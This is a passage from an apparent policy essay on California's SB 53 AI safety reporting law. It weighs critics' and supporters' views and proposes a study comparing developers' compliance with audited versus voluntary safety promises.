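The argument for rules like SB 53 starts from governments' limited knowledge of AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., Carnegie Endowment) argues that developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state should let them design their own practices and then verify their claims. It considers SB 53 insufficient and argues that California also needs to build up its capacity to evaluate AI systems and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

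Critics who find SB 53 too weak include its author, State Senator Scott Wiener. He told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, but later told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, also said that the earlier bill could have led to compulsory audits and an obligation to prevent such incidents. Before Newsom signed SB 53, San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* reported that legislators had weakened the bill's provision on reporting hacking incidents.

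The British committee goes further and wants a regulator that can require independent verification, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a release. A bad report could then stop a product, so developers would have more reason to act before writing one. They would also have more reason to make the report look good, so the checks would have to be much stronger than California's.

Other critics worry about cost and duplication. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom about the cost of fragmented regulation and asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones. Diario TI notes that the letter did not mention SB 53 by name, so calling it opposition to that bill may be too strong. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret his opposition and that regulation should be federal.

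Writing the reports is unlikely to be a heavy expense for a company with revenue above $500 million. It would be a more serious problem if the few people who understand the models well enough to test them spent their time filling in several governments' forms. Shared definitions and a common form would reduce this work without weakening the duty.

Newsom raised a different objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed, and may apply more strongly, because people who see a long safety report published on a government-mandated schedule could easily assume that somebody in government has checked it.

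Supporters and critics disagree mainly about how soon serious harm is likely. A law that mostly gathers information could lead to better rules before they are needed if that harm is some years away, but if it is close, the law wastes time when stronger rules would have helped. The events of 2026 support the critics' view that the problem is urgent. It is less clear from those events whether legislators can learn quickly. California did pass laws on audits within a year, but the incidents that drew its attention to the problem came to light outside SB 53's reporting system.

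### A study that the state laws would allow

California's law began a year before those of New York and Illinois, and Illinois adds compulsory audits a year after that. Researchers can't use these staggered dates to make the usual comparison between places with a law and places still waiting for one. A large developer such as Google already comes under California's law, publishes one framework for the whole world, and doesn't test its models more carefully for customers in one state than in another.

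Researchers could compare different promises by the same developer instead. Illinois auditors will check whether developers follow their compulsory frameworks, but not necessarily whether they keep the extra promises in their voluntary policies. Suppose that in 2027 developers keep 70% of the promises in their frameworks and 65% of the voluntary ones, and that in 2028 they keep 85% and 70%. The estimated effect of the audits is

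(85 − 70) − (70 − 65) = 10 percentage points.

This removes the effect of anything that makes a developer more careful in general, such as a new chief executive or a frightening incident, if both kinds of promise would otherwise have improved equally.

The researchers would need to copy every promise before the end of 2026. Otherwise a developer could raise its score by deleting the promises it found hardest to keep, or by moving them to the voluntary policy before the auditors arrived. The researchers should report deleted promises separately, since a shorter list would also be an effect of the law. They would also need access to internal records from 2027, because the study is meant to check a developer's own account of whether it kept its promises.

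Comparing whole companies would give much weaker evidence. If a law newly covered three of six similar developers, all three could improve more than any of the others, and that result would still occur by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six.

Random checks would make the study stronger. The auditors could choose half of each developer's promises at random, tell the developer in advance that they will test those in depth, and then test the rest without warning. With six developers and 40 promises each, researchers could compare 120 promises that developers expected to be tested on with 120 that they did not, enough to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points. A developer might neglect the second group to concentrate on the first, which would exaggerate the benefit of checking, so the researchers would have to see whether compliance in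 the second group had fallen since the year before.
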